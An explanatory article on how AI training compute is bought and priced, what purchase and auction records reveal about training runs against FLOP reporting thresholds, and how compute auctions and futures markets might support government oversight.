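# Allocating AI Training Compute and Using the Records for Oversight

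## How AI compute is bought and what a purchase record contains

Compute is computing power for training or running AI models. It comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres and connect so that many can work on a single job. A developer, meaning any company or group that trains AI models, needs a great deal of it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues found in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the compute used to train notable models had doubled roughly every six months since 2010.

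AI compute is in short supply in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that by March it was nearly impossible to rent three of Nvidia's main data-centre chips, the H100, H200 and B200, for any length of time. CoreWeave is a large US compute provider, meaning a company that rents out AI chips it owns or controls. In August its chief executive described its capacity as "sold out", with a backlog of $104 billion (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*).

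An auction, a private contract, a tradable permit or an official's decision can determine who gets AI chips. Each leaves an allocation record of who received how much compute, of what kind, where, when, at what price and, sometimes, for what purpose. Companies keep these records mainly to send correct invoices. The records appeal to governments that want to know who is training large models because much of the paperwork already exists.

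### Units, and the two uses of a chip

Researchers measure the total computation of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Sellers usually measure compute in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one AI chip for one hour. A new chip can perform several times as many operations in an hour as an old one, so converting GPU-hours into FLOP requires knowing which chip was used.

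A training run is the computation that produces a model. Chips run large amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjust its internal numbers, often for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single running copy may need only a few dozen chips, while a large training run uses thousands. But popular models run in many copies at once, and inference takes the larger share of all AI compute. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, estimated around 2021 that inference made up 90% of its workload.

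Most proposals for overseeing compute focus on training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing rules and proposals, found that their compute thresholds typically contain no assumptions about inference. This makes purchase records harder to interpret, because many of the same chips can be used for either training or inference, and a buyer can switch them between the two without a new agreement.

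### Ways of obtaining compute

A customer who rents on demand pays for the hours used, without further commitment, but may find no machine available. In spot rental, the provider sells otherwise idle capacity at a lower price and may take it back at short notice, which is why Microsoft associates spot machines with interruptible work. A small job can save its progress and resume later, but spot rental is poorly suited to a run that needs thousands of chips working in step for three months.

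Reservations give more certainty. Under AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, a customer picks a machine type, a region, a number of machines and a start date up to eight weeks ahead. The customer cannot cancel. One block holds up to 64 machines, and one organisation can hold up to 256 machines on any date. A reservation lasts one to 14 days, or a multiple of seven days up to 182, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. The buyer sees the price beforehand and pays in full at purchase, as Yun explained on AWS's news blog.

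Large buyers get compute through long private contracts, which seem to account for most of the market's value. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* puts revenue at $5.1 billion, most of it from committed contracts, whose average length rose from four years to five. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that cloud companies that once rented out clusters without a long commitment now require commitments of several years, often with as much as 30% paid upfront and sometimes with a guarantor. *Startups sufocadas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that Microsoft asks customers for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to take at least 1,000 of them for a year. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to lease more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity from SpaceX in a deal worth up to $45 billion.

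Finally, a company can build its own cluster, as Meta and Google do, in which case no compute is sold. Managers divide the chips among teams. People who spoke to Hindustan Times said that at Google, co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process in favour of projects he thinks important. An outsider might find a record of the chips' purchase from the manufacturer, but the record of which team used them, and for what, stays inside the company.

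When compute is sold through a middleman, the purchase record is split. The data centre's owner has the middleman's name, and perhaps only the middleman has the user's. SF Compute, a San Francisco company, vets other firms' data centres and rents out their chips. Some venture-capital firms reserve whole clusters and sublet them to the startups they fund, and startups that bought too much compute resell the surplus.

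### The fields of an allocation record

FOCUS, an open specification now in version 1.4, defines a common format for cloud billing data. It has columns for the billing account, the quantity consumed and its unit, the region, the start and end of each charge, and the price before and after discounts. Other columns link a charge to a capacity reservation or a long-term contract, and distinguish the company that sells a service from the company that hosts the machines. Another column records the mode of purchase by classifying prices as standard, dynamic or committed, according to Microsoft's guide to the format.

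| Field | Usual form | Who holds it today |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Billing account, payment details, signature on a contract | The provider that sends the invoice; after a resale, often only the reseller |
| Quantity | GPU-hours or machine-hours | Provider and customer |
| Chip type | Machine model or product code | Provider and customer |
| Place | Region, sometimes a zone within it | Provider and customer; the host has the exact building |
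| Time | Start and end of each charge | Provider and customer |
| Price | List price, contract price, amount billed | Provider and customer; lenders and price-index firms may have part of it |
| Stated purpose | Labels that the customer may attach | The customer, and the provider if the customer attaches labels |

Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they have to track the volume of compute accurately. Sastry and colleagues give this as a reason to use such data. Some providers track more than volume. Exame reports that Microsoft can withdraw Blackwell chips that a customer leaves idle for a few hours, a rule it could hardly enforce without monitoring whether the chips are in use.

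Prices are slightly less private than the table suggests. CoreWeave borrows against its customer contracts, so its lenders have a reason to examine them. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* covers prices by length of contract, from on-demand to five years.

Purchase records are weak on identity and purpose. A billing account identifies the payer, which may be a subsidiary or a reseller. Purpose appears in a FOCUS bill only through tags, which customers write for their own budgeting and can leave blank. The designers of FOCUS admit a column only if it helps someone manage spending, so none of the columns records whether a machine was training a model.

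### From GPU-hours to FLOP

The conversion that an overseer would want to make is short:

total FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × effective FLOP per second per chip

A buyer who runs 10,000 chips for 90 days (2,160 hours) purchases 21.6 million GPU-hours. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so if each chip performs an effective 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the total is 10,000 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 4 × 10^14, or about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

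A US executive order of 2023, which has since lapsed, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. One chip at the same rate delivers about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so reaching the threshold in that time takes about 32,000 chips, or some 69 million GPU-hours. Hindustan Times mentions a startup that needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run, which would be around 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1/400 of the threshold.

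The sum uses three fields of the record: quantity, time and chip type. It has no need of the buyer's name, the place, the price or the purpose. (Price can stand in for a missing quantity. At the $2.35 per H100-hour that Exame gives for one-year contracts in March 2026, 21.6 million GPU-hours would cost about $51 million, and someone who had only the invoice total could work backwards.)

The rest is assumed, starting with the effective rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. An H100 has a rated peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so this rate assumes that the chip achieves 40% of its peak. Chips run below their peak partly because they lose time waiting for data and for one another. The same purchase yields 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% of peak and 3.9 × 10^25 at 50%, and the bill doesn't show which percentage is right.

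The calculation also assumes that the chips were in use, but rented chips can sit idle. Exame cites a report by the software company Cast AI that found 95% of GPU capacity idle across thousands of organisations, which had bought more than they needed because they feared losing access later. A frontier developer presumably wastes far less. The calculation also treats all 21.6 million GPU-hours as one training run, but a real customer would probably divide them among experiments, several models and inference.

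Those last two assumptions raise the estimate. Another lowers it, because a developer may have contracts with several providers or also use its own chips, in which case one provider's record covers only part of its compute.

A record of quantity can fairly reliably rule out a training run that reaches the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A reservation of 256 AWS H100 machines, with eight chips each, for the maximum of 182 days would deliver about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the effective rate above, roughly an eighth of the threshold. Somebody planning a run of 10^26 FLOP will therefore almost certainly need a negotiated contract or a private cluster. The margin also depends on the numerical precision used in training. The 90-day purchase of 10,000 H100s could deliver at most about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP at the chips' full 16-bit peak, which is below the threshold, but training in 8-bit arithmetic doubles the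 peak and raises the maximum above it.

### Why governments look to compute

The usual vocabulary for this subject comes from a February 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen from OpenAI, universities and research institutes. They argued that compute could strengthen three capacities of government. Visibility is the ability to understand who is developing and using advanced AI, for example through reports of large training runs. Allocation is the ability to steer AI development by changing who has compute, for example by giving academics time on a public supercomputer. Enforcement is the ability to respond when someone breaks a rule, for example by cutting off their access to chips. The paper acknowledges that the three overlap, since refusing chips to an offender is both allocation and enforcement.

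*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts twenty technical mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, with no category for allocation. The older scheme from Sastry and colleagues is more useful for purchase records if allocation is defined more broadly. They use the term for something policymakers do deliberately, but ordinary markets also allocate compute every day. The possibility considered here is that allocating compute by any method also produces visibility.

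Their case that governments can govern compute at all rests on four properties:

- It is detectable. A large AI cluster has tens of thousands of chips, draws tens of megawatts and fills a building that satellites can usually find.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same moment. Data and algorithms, by contrast, cost almost nothing to copy.
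- It is quantifiable, because anyone with access can count chips and look up their speed.
- Its supply is concentrated. When they wrote, one company (TSMC) made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, one (ASML) made the lithography machines that TSMC depends on, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design.

High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of the paper, so a rule about them could exclude phones and games consoles.

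These four properties are good reasons to think that a government could find out who has how much compute, but weaker reasons to think it could find out why they have it, because all four belong to the hardware. Sastry and colleagues say that locating a data centre does not identify the models inside it, and that a chip receives only a stream of very low-level instructions, from which it is hard to tell what the computation is for.

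People who accept all of this still disagree about how to allocate compute and what buyers should have to disclose. Supporters of open auctions want competing bids to decide who gets the chips and at what price. Advocates of compute futures, contracts that fix a price now for compute at a later date, expect the market's supervisor to learn from traders' positions. Others would leave sales as they are but require providers to identify their customers and report large training runs. A more restrictive proposal would cap total compute and let developers trade permits to use a share of it. Some would have officials allocate compute according to the purpose applicants declare. Others want tight limits on what any buyer must reveal, arguing that an order for compute gives away a developer's plans. These groups disagree about what allocation records can show about training and its purpose, whether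 reporting can protect buyers' secrets, and how much it would burden the market.

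## The case for selling compute by open auction

A company that wants several thousand chips for a training run usually has to ask for a quote. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes an AI company's chief operating officer telephoning AWS or CoreWeave for a price. This makes it hard to shop around, particularly for a buyer who would accept any of several configurations if the price were right. Some economists who design markets think this is a poor way to allocate such scarce chips and want buyers to bid for them openly.

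The best known of them is Paul Milgrom of Stanford, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on auctions. He helped design the auctions that the US government has used since 1994 to sell radio spectrum, which officials had assigned for decades before that. In July 2025 his firm, Auctionomics, joined OneChronos, which runs an auction-based trading system for US shares, in a plan for what the two companies called the first financial market for GPU compute.

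### Hidden prices and idle chips

Sellers know much more about prices than buyers. According to Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?*, Nvidia's B200 rented for an average of $3.82 an hour in private trades in April 2026, against a listed rate of $5.24. The newer B300 averaged $4.03, against a listed $5.20. A buyer who rented 1,000 B200s for 90 days at the listed rate would have paid about $3.1 million more than one who paid the average private price. If an auction house had published the lower price, the first buyer could have refused to pay more.

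Private deals also leave chips idle. In Markets Media's *Ornn Compute Raises $33m Seed Round* (2026), Ornn, a startup that brokers compute, calls compute one of today's scarcest and most underused resources. It can be both because buyers hoard capacity. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026, customers with on-demand machines would not give them up even as prices rose.

Some surplus compute gets used when buyers can easily resell it. SF Compute says that customers on its platform recover an average of 25% of what they spend by reselling unused time, which reduces the net price of compute bought at $4.50 an hour to $3.375. The company has a commercial interest in reporting a high figure, and its customers may buy extra because they know they can resell it. Even so, a quarter of the bill is a lot for buyers to lose if they have no resale market.

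Finding a new customer by telephone takes time, and owners can't later sell the GPU-hours that go unused during the search. In November 2026, new US rules hit Asian data centres that had counted on renting chips to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* quotes the head of a New York startup as saying that the owners were trying to broker the excess into the US. In an open auction, they would have offered those chips to every buyer at once.

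Negotiation favours large customers too. A contract for 50 chips presumably takes a provider nearly as much work as one for 5,000, which helps explain Microsoft's minimum order of 1,000 Blackwell chips for a year. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* attributes the growth of compute brokers to startups that struggle to compete with large companies for access. An auction can accept a bid for a single machine with almost no extra work.

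Rich bidders would still win most of the time. Economists who say that an auction moves chips to those who value them most are measuring value by willingness to pay, so a university lab with a good idea and a small grant will lose to a well-funded company with a mediocre one. The auction's designers can reply that money already decides private deals, where buyers also need size and connections. Silvia Console Battilana, who runs Auctionomics, argues in Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market* that daily resale and prices fixed in advance would particularly help startups and universities. An auctioneer can also adjust bidders' buying power. US spectrum auctions have given small firms discounts on their bids, and Google gave its teams budgets when it auctioned machines internally. These arguments work well against defenders of private contracts,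 but less well against people who think ability to pay shouldn't decide who gets compute at all.

The designers also expect open prices to increase supply, because investors could judge more easily what a new data centre would earn. Salmon argues that operators could also build larger sites sooner if they agreed to cut back their power use when demand peaks. Data centres now promise customers 99.999% uptime, so they draw power even at those moments, which worries utilities and slows approval. An operator that cut back would sell 98% or 99% reliability instead, and would need a liquid market because it would often have spare hours to sell at the last minute. But Salmon concedes that a transparent market might increase demand faster than supply and raise sellers' margins.

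### Second-price and uniform-price auctions

In a sealed second-price auction, each buyer submits a secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. This makes it safe for buyers to bid what the machine is worth to them. If a machine is worth $16 an hour to a buyer, bidding more changes the result only when a rival has also bid more than $16, and then the buyer wins and overpays. Bidding less never lowers the price, because the highest rival bid sets it, but it can lose the buyer a machine that would have sold for less than $16. So buyers don't have to guess what others will bid, and the machine goes to whoever values it most.

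The same reasoning covers several identical machines, provided that each buyer wants only one and all the winners pay the highest losing bid. Mithril, a cloud company, rents out spot machines this way. Mithril's *Spot auction mechanics* gives an example with three machines and six bids, of $23, $21, $16, $13, $12 and $8 an hour. The top three bidders win and each pays $13. Mithril calls this a second-price auction, though economists would usually call it a uniform-price auction, since every winner pays the same clearing price, the price at which the quantity demanded equals the quantity on sale. (Just above $13, buyers want exactly three machines.)

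Mithril runs its auction continuously and reallocates the machines whenever someone adds or cancels a bid or the capacity changes. If one of the three machines leaves the pool, the price rises to $16 and the $16 bidder loses its machine with five minutes' warning. A newcomer who bids $13.01 wins nothing but raises the price for everyone by a cent. A dishonest operator could use a fake bid to raise the price to $15.99 in the same way, so buyers have to trust the operator or have someone audit its records.

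In a uniform-price auction, where every winner pays the highest losing bid, honest bidding is not always best for a buyer that wants more than one machine. Suppose three machines are for sale. A developer values two of them at $20 an hour each, and three rivals bid $16, $13 and $5 for one each. If the developer bids for two, the price is $13 and it gains 2 × (20 − 13) = $14 an hour. If it bids for only one, the $13 bidder also wins, the price falls to $5 and the developer gains 20 − 5 = $15 an hour. A machine worth $20 an hour to the developer then goes to a rival that values it at $13. Frontier developers want thousands of machines, so this problem could be severe in an auction with only a few of them bidding.

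Sellers can do something similar by withholding supply. Given Mithril's six bids, an owner of five machines earns 5 × $8 = $40 an hour by renting out all of them, but 4 × $12 = $48 by leaving one switched off. An owner of only two of the five would earn $16 from renting out both or $12 from renting out one, so would offer both. The damage sellers can do therefore depends on how much of the supply each one controls.

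*Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) describes compute as "profoundly monopolized at key points in the supply chain". The rental business is less concentrated, at least by number of firms. Carmen Li, chief executive of the marketplace Compute Exchange, estimates in SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange adds GPU inventory manager to simplify AI infrastructure purchases* (2026) that there are now hundreds of specialised GPU clouds. Auctioning rental time does not reduce Nvidia's power in the chip market, but it does create evidence against sellers that withhold capacity, because an authority that knows a seller's capacity can compare it with what the seller offered each week.

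### Bidding for two months at once

Some of the machines a training run needs may be useless without the rest, so Mithril treats a bid for several machines as all-or-nothing. It fills bids in order of price per machine, starting with the highest, and skips any bid for more machines than remain. No bidder gets only part of a cluster, but the machines can go to buyers who value them less. Suppose three machines are available, one buyer bids $23 an hour for one machine, another bids $22 each for three, and two more bid $16 and $13 for one each. Mithril gives the machines to the $23, $16 and $13 bidders, who value them at $52 an hour in total, even though the buyer it skipped valued them at $66.

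A package auction, or combinatorial auction, avoids this. Bidders can again place a single all-or-nothing bid on several items, but the auctioneer compares combinations of bids and accepts the most valuable one. OneChronos and Auctionomics plan to sell compute this way.

The gain is clearest when the items are periods of time. Suppose a provider is selling use of a cluster in January and February. Developer A values the two months together at $10 million, because its training run needs both, and either month alone is worth nothing to it. Developer B values January at $6 million, and Developer C values February at $3 million. In a package auction, A's $10 million bid beats the combined $9 million from B and C, so A gets both months. Under the second-price principle applied to packages, A pays $9 million, the value that B and C lose because A wins.

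Suppose the provider instead sells the months separately, January first. A expects February to cost about 3, so it is willing to pay up to 7 for January and wins it at B's value of 6. If C's value for February is 3, A pays 9 in total and makes a profit. But if C's value turns out to be 5, A has already paid 6 and will lose money whether or not it buys February, as the table shows.

| C's value for February | Separate sales, January first | Package auction |
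|---|---|---|
| $3 million | A gets both months for 9 and gains 1 | A gets both months for 9 and gains 1 |
| $5 million | A pays 6 for January, then either pays 5 for February and loses 1, or stops and loses 6 | B gets January and C gets February; A pays nothing |

Economists call this the exposure problem. It does harm even when nobody loses money, because a cautious A might not bid for January, and B and C would then get months that are worth 9 to them but 10 to A.

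In a package auction, however, the winners can pay less in total than a losing bidder offered. When C's value is 5, the second-price principle charges B only 5, since B's presence deprives A of 10 but lets C gain 5. By the same reasoning, C pays 4. Together they pay $9 million for a cluster for which A offered $10 million, and both A and the provider could fairly complain. Designers of some spectrum auctions have fixed this by raising the winners' payments until no losing group has offered more, though this makes honest bidding slightly less safe.

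The designers also offer the package format as an answer to the common objection that chips aren't uniform enough to trade. The AI news outlet Transformer points out that an oil contract specifies a grade of crude, a place and a delivery date, while compute has no settled unit. According to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, Elon Musk said in December 2026 that large blocks of well-networked GPUs were becoming much more expensive, while blocks of fewer than about 5,000, used where network speed mattered little, were getting cheaper. With prices moving in opposite directions, a single clearing price per GPU-hour would have been wrong for both kinds of block.

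That is a strong argument against selling compute like wheat, but a weaker one against package auctions, which designers developed for items that differ, such as spectrum licences in different regions. In a package auction, a bidder can list alternatives. Salmon describes one buyer who would prefer B200 chips but would accept more hours on H100s for slightly less money, and another who would let someone with an urgent job interrupt its work if the price reflected that. Software agents would turn a plain-English description of these preferences into a formal bid. The seller still has to define exactly what is on offer, and Console Battilana told Upstarts Media that her team had spent much of its time on this. Milgrom declined to explain the definition in detail and called it "part of the magic sauce", so outsiders can't yet judge whether it works.

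More expressive bids also make the winners harder to compute. Forty bids form about a trillion possible combinations, and no known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly. Hours of computation are acceptable in a weekly sale of big clusters, but too slow for a spot market that reprices every few minutes.

### Which auctions have opened

OneChronos has the most ambitious plan, which is also among the slowest. In July 2025 the company declined to name any business that had signed up. In August 2026 it was still awaiting federal approval, according to Axios' *The push to create a futures market for AI compute* (2026). Its chief executive, Kelly Littlepage, expected the market to be operating by the end of the year. It needs approval partly because it would also trade compute futures.

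Compute Exchange launched in January 2025 as an auction-based exchange and held its first post-launch auction on 25 February. The company says one bidder started low, raised its bid and secured compute within minutes. It soon claimed to have "facilitated over $1 billion in compute supply", and raised the figure to $2 billion by August. The claim doesn't distinguish capacity offered for sale from capacity bought.

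The company planned to hold auctions weekly and eventually daily. By September 2026, though, SiliconANGLE was describing a request-for-quotation service, in which the company sends a buyer's requirements to suitable providers and they reply with offers. The company still aimed to automate matching. Requests ranged from one machine to 20,000, and the company had filled at most about 40% of the requested volume because it lacked inventory.

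Fluence, a Swiss-based company, opened auctions for reserved clusters on 4 August 2026. A buyer can publish its requirements and let providers compete, or a provider can list a cluster and let buyers compete. Fluence (2026) announced more than 6,000 GPUs in 13 countries at the opening, including blocks of 1,024, but this figure also counts capacity on offer. Computable, a startup, took bids until 31 July 2026 for a cluster of H100 machines from August to January. According to Computable's *Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026), each sealed bid named a number of machines, the weeks and a price, and winners paid what they had bid. A winner who bids the full amount the machines are worth to it gains nothing under that rule, so buyers bid less and have to guess how much less.

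These markets are small by the standards of frontier AI. At the effective rate used earlier, a block of 1,024 H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, would deliver about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. That is about a thirtieth of the lapsed US reporting threshold. A 90-day run at the threshold would take 32,000 H100s, more than five times the number of chips in Fluence's opening list. Compute Exchange reported $2 billion for its first months, while Anthropic signed a single lease with SpaceX worth up to $45 billion.

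One reason may be that sellers don't need an auction in a shortage. Salmon observes that vendors like the pricing power they get from private quotes, although they would also like to compete for every contract in the world. Fluence's chief executive, Tom Trowbridge, expects auctions to help buyers when chips are scarce and providers when clusters sit empty, but so far the evidence comes only from a period of scarcity.

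### Designs borrowed from other markets

The economist Peter Cramton, another auction specialist, founded the consultancy Forward Market Design. Its report *The Race to Build Compute Markets* argues that most builders of the new marketplaces copy stock exchanges, cloud spot markets or cryptocurrency token markets without asking whether those designs suit compute. Compute becomes a different product at each stage between the owner of the hardware and the user: raw chips become capacity that a customer can reserve, then scheduled jobs, then a service with guarantees.

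Owners of compute want contracts long enough to borrow against, since the hardware is expensive and outlasts any one job, while users want short-term access that follows their launches and experiments. Amazon and Microsoft can handle this mismatch because they own the machines and also sell to the users. A marketplace can't, so it has to choose which stage of the supply chain to serve, and according to Forward Market Design many try to serve both ends and satisfy neither. The firm compares Zillow, where people mostly buy homes, with Airbnb, where they rent them for a few nights; a design that works for one would fail for the other.

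Even at the right stage, the designer faces a trade-off over how much to standardise contracts. Identical contracts attract many buyers and sellers, but the standard product may not be what a given buyer needs. A contract that specifies the exact network, memory and location fits its buyer, but few others will want to trade it.

These are reasons not to use one auction format, such as Mithril's spot auction, for every kind of job, but they are not reasons to reject auctions in general. Cramton's firm itself sells market design. The comparison with spectrum is also limited. A government sells a spectrum licence once and the buyer uses it for years, so an auction lasting months does no harm, whereas an hour of compute is worthless once it has passed.

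Zang and Andrade (2025), in *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility*, start from that last fact and propose a market in which users don't bid. Both work at Gensyn, a company that builds decentralised compute networks. They object that auctions are slow, exclude smaller participants and fail to reflect conditions in real time. They would instead use an automated market maker, a program that sets the price by formula. This relies on recent techniques that let a job pause on one machine and resume without errors on another of similar speed, which makes hours on machines in the same speed class interchangeable.

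The program calculates the load by dividing the number of jobs by the number of providers willing to work at a preset floor price. If the load is 1 or less, the floor price applies. Above 1, the price rises with the load, but more and more slowly. For example, suppose the floor is $2, 100 providers accept it, and the price formula is $2 × √load. If buyers will pay $3 each for 225 jobs, the load is 2.25 and the formula gives $3, so the price stays at $3. Zang and Andrade prove that there is always exactly one such price, because raising the price reduces the number of jobs and therefore the load.

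Each job then goes to the cheapest provider that is available for long enough. That provider receives the lower of the posted price and the next-cheapest suitable provider's cost. This is the second-price rule applied to sellers, and it makes reporting costs honestly the best strategy for providers.

Giving each job to the cheapest available provider can also waste capacity. For example, one provider might be free for two hours at a cost of $3 an hour, and another for four hours at $1. A two-hour job arrives and goes to the cheaper provider. If a four-hour job comes next, neither provider can take it, but both jobs could have been done if the first had gone to the more expensive provider. Zang and Andrade prove that the method always serves at least half as many jobs as the best possible matching, and that in the worst case it serves only half. They acknowledge that the bad case becomes more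 realistic with data centres, which tend to be cheap and available for long periods.

The model has a more basic limit for allocating training compute, because it describes a job by its budget, deadline and minimum length but not the number of chips it needs, and it counts every completed job as equally valuable. It might work well for small jobs on scattered machines, but it doesn't address developer A's problem.

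### What each format records

| Format | What the buyer states | What the record shows about value |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-price spot auction (Mithril) | Number of machines, maximum price | Roughly what a machine is worth to the buyer, if it bids honestly |
| Pay-as-bid auction by the week (Computable) | Number of machines, weeks, price | A minimum, since buyers bid below their value |
| Auction of reserved clusters (Fluence) | Chip model, quantity, region, dates, budget | The budget and the history of bids |
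| Request for quotation (Compute Exchange) | Technical requirements | The offers and the price accepted |
| Package auction (OneChronos and Auctionomics, planned) | Combinations of chips and periods, with alternatives | What the whole job is worth, and what each alternative is worth |
| Posted price (Zang and Andrade) | Length of the job | Only that the job was worth at least the price |

In any auction format, the auctioneer can determine the winners from quantities, dates and prices, without knowing what the compute is for. Fluence's intended uses include both training and large-scale inference, and it would rank bids for either in the same way.

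A package bid reveals a lot about the buyer's plans. If A buys January and February in separate sales, the record shows two ordinary purchases. A's package bid for both months shows that A has a single job of a certain size that will take both months, that half of it would be useless, and that A expects it to be worth $10 million. The operator learns this before the job begins, whereas an invoice usually comes after the chips have done their work. Computable took bids in July for weeks as late as January, so the notice could be half a year. A bid with alternatives may reveal more. If a buyer would accept either 1,000 B200s or 2,500 H100s for the same weeks, the ratio is the buyer's own estimate of the chips' relative speed on that job. An outsider with only a bill has to assume that ratio.

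The auction's records also include losing bids and unmet requests. The largest request Compute Exchange has received was for about 160,000 GPUs, assuming the usual eight per machine. That is five times as many as the 90-day run at the reporting threshold would take. Whether or not anyone filled the request, somebody considered a purchase of that size. In a private market, only the providers they contacted would have known.

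A developer may prefer not to bid this way for the same reason. Some marketplaces withhold names at first, as Fluence does for both sides until the deal stage, and cryptography could let an auctioneer find the winners without reading the bids. A developer that wanted to conceal a run could also bid for January and February separately, or through different subsidiaries. But it would then face the exposure problem again and might pay 6 for a month it couldn't use. The package auction therefore gives buyers a financial reason to describe their plans accurately, at least to the auctioneer.

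Resale makes an auction's record of who holds the chips less reliable, just as it does a private seller's. Salmon expects every buyer in a liquid market to become a potential reseller. But if the resale happens on the same exchange, the operator sees the transfer and can record the new holder.

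## The case for compute futures and what their supervisor would see

A compute future lets developers and owners of chips fix a price months or years ahead. Unlike an auction, it leaves the rental market to decide who gets chips. The main contracts that US exchanges have designed are settled in cash rather than compute. When a contract ends, one trader pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the going rate for renting a GPU.

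### One chip for one month

Cash settlement needs a published rental price. The data company Silicon Data produces daily indexes of the cost of renting an H100 or a B200 on demand. The exchange operator CME Group plans to list a future on each index at NYMEX, one of its exchanges. Under CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for an average month. Traders could buy or sell contracts for any of the next 36 months, and a one-cent change in the hourly price would change a contract's value by $7.30.

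Suppose a developer will need 1,000 H100s next June, and the June contract trades at $2.50 an hour. The developer buys 1,000 contracts in case the price rises. A data-centre owner that will have 1,000 H100s to rent out in June sells 1,000 contracts in case it falls. In June both use the ordinary rental market, at a price that (for simplicity) equals the index.

| Index in June | Rent for 730,000 GPU-hours | Developer's futures | Owner's futures | Developer's net cost and owner's net income |
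|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $2,190,000 | Gain $365,000 | Lose $365,000 | $1,825,000 |
| $2.00 | $1,460,000 | Lose $365,000 | Gain $365,000 | $1,825,000 |

Either way, the developer pays $2.50 an hour and the owner earns $2.50. The protection is cheap. CME plans to charge a non-member a total of $6.85 for a contract traded on its electronic platform and held to settlement, which is less than one cent per GPU-hour.

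A real hedge would be less exact, because the developer's rent may not follow the index. Elon Musk observed that prices for large and small blocks of GPUs can move in opposite directions. If the developer's rent rose from $2.50 to $2.90 while the on-demand index fell to $2.20, the developer would pay 40 cents more for each hour of compute and lose another 30 cents on its futures, leaving it worse off than if it had not hedged.

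Hedgers also need cash, because futures exchanges collect losses daily, long before a lower price saves a developer anything on rent. A developer that hedged 10,000 chips for three months would hold 30,000 contracts, and if the hourly price fell by 50 cents, it would have to pay about $11 million. A big company could manage that more easily than a startup. In a shortage like that of 2026, a successful hedge would bring in money but wouldn't secure any chips.

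### The exchanges' case

The exchanges argue mainly that compute has become too large a cost to leave unhedged. Carmen Li, who runs Silicon Data and the marketplace Compute Exchange, said in the August launch announcement (CME Group, 2026) that two companies buying the same GPU capacity could pay wildly different prices without knowing which had the better deal. A public index would let them compare their quotes with a common price, and futures would add a price for each month of the next three years.

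Lenders might gain even more than developers. They have financed many data centres with GPUs as collateral, and they lose money if rental prices collapse before the borrower repays. A lender could sell futures against that risk, or require the borrower to do so. *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (Kutler, 2026) reports that Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, expects such instruments to reduce the cost of capital. If he is right, cheaper loans would pay for more data centres and eventually ease the shortage. DRW backs Silicon Data and plans to trade the contracts, so Wilson has an interest in their success. The mechanism is still plausible, and it has worked in other capital-intensive industries.

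Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), CME's US rival, has made similar plans. Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down*, cite its 19 May announcement with the compute broker Ornn. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* describes an ICE contract that would settle against NATIVX COIL, an index of computing capacity and connectivity adjusted for energy use. Such an index could remain usable after any one chip model becomes obsolete, whereas the H100 may be obsolete before the last of CME's 36 monthly contracts expires. But developers rent particular chips, so the index would probably track their bills less closely.

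The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended improving the financial market for compute so that startups and academics could get access to large amounts of compute. Futures would help them only indirectly, by making lenders more willing to finance capacity or by making a small company's costs more predictable, and wouldn't move a startup up the queue for chips.

### What worries the regulator

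The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises futures exchanges. On 21 August 2026 it published its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), which sets out preliminary views and asks 23 questions but proposes no rules. US law allows an exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Whether a cash-settled contract meets that standard depends largely on the index used to settle it.

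The CFTC's preliminary understanding is that prices form mainly in opaque private deals, and that these deals account for most of the market's economic value. It hasn't measured this, and it asked respondents for data. CoreWeave's accounts are consistent with this view, since most of its revenue comes from committed contracts. Compute Desk (2026) also describes bulk, reserved capacity sold privately as the majority of the trade, but it builds its published rental indexes from those deals, so it has a reason to emphasise them. The claim is probably right, though nobody has published a reliable percentage.

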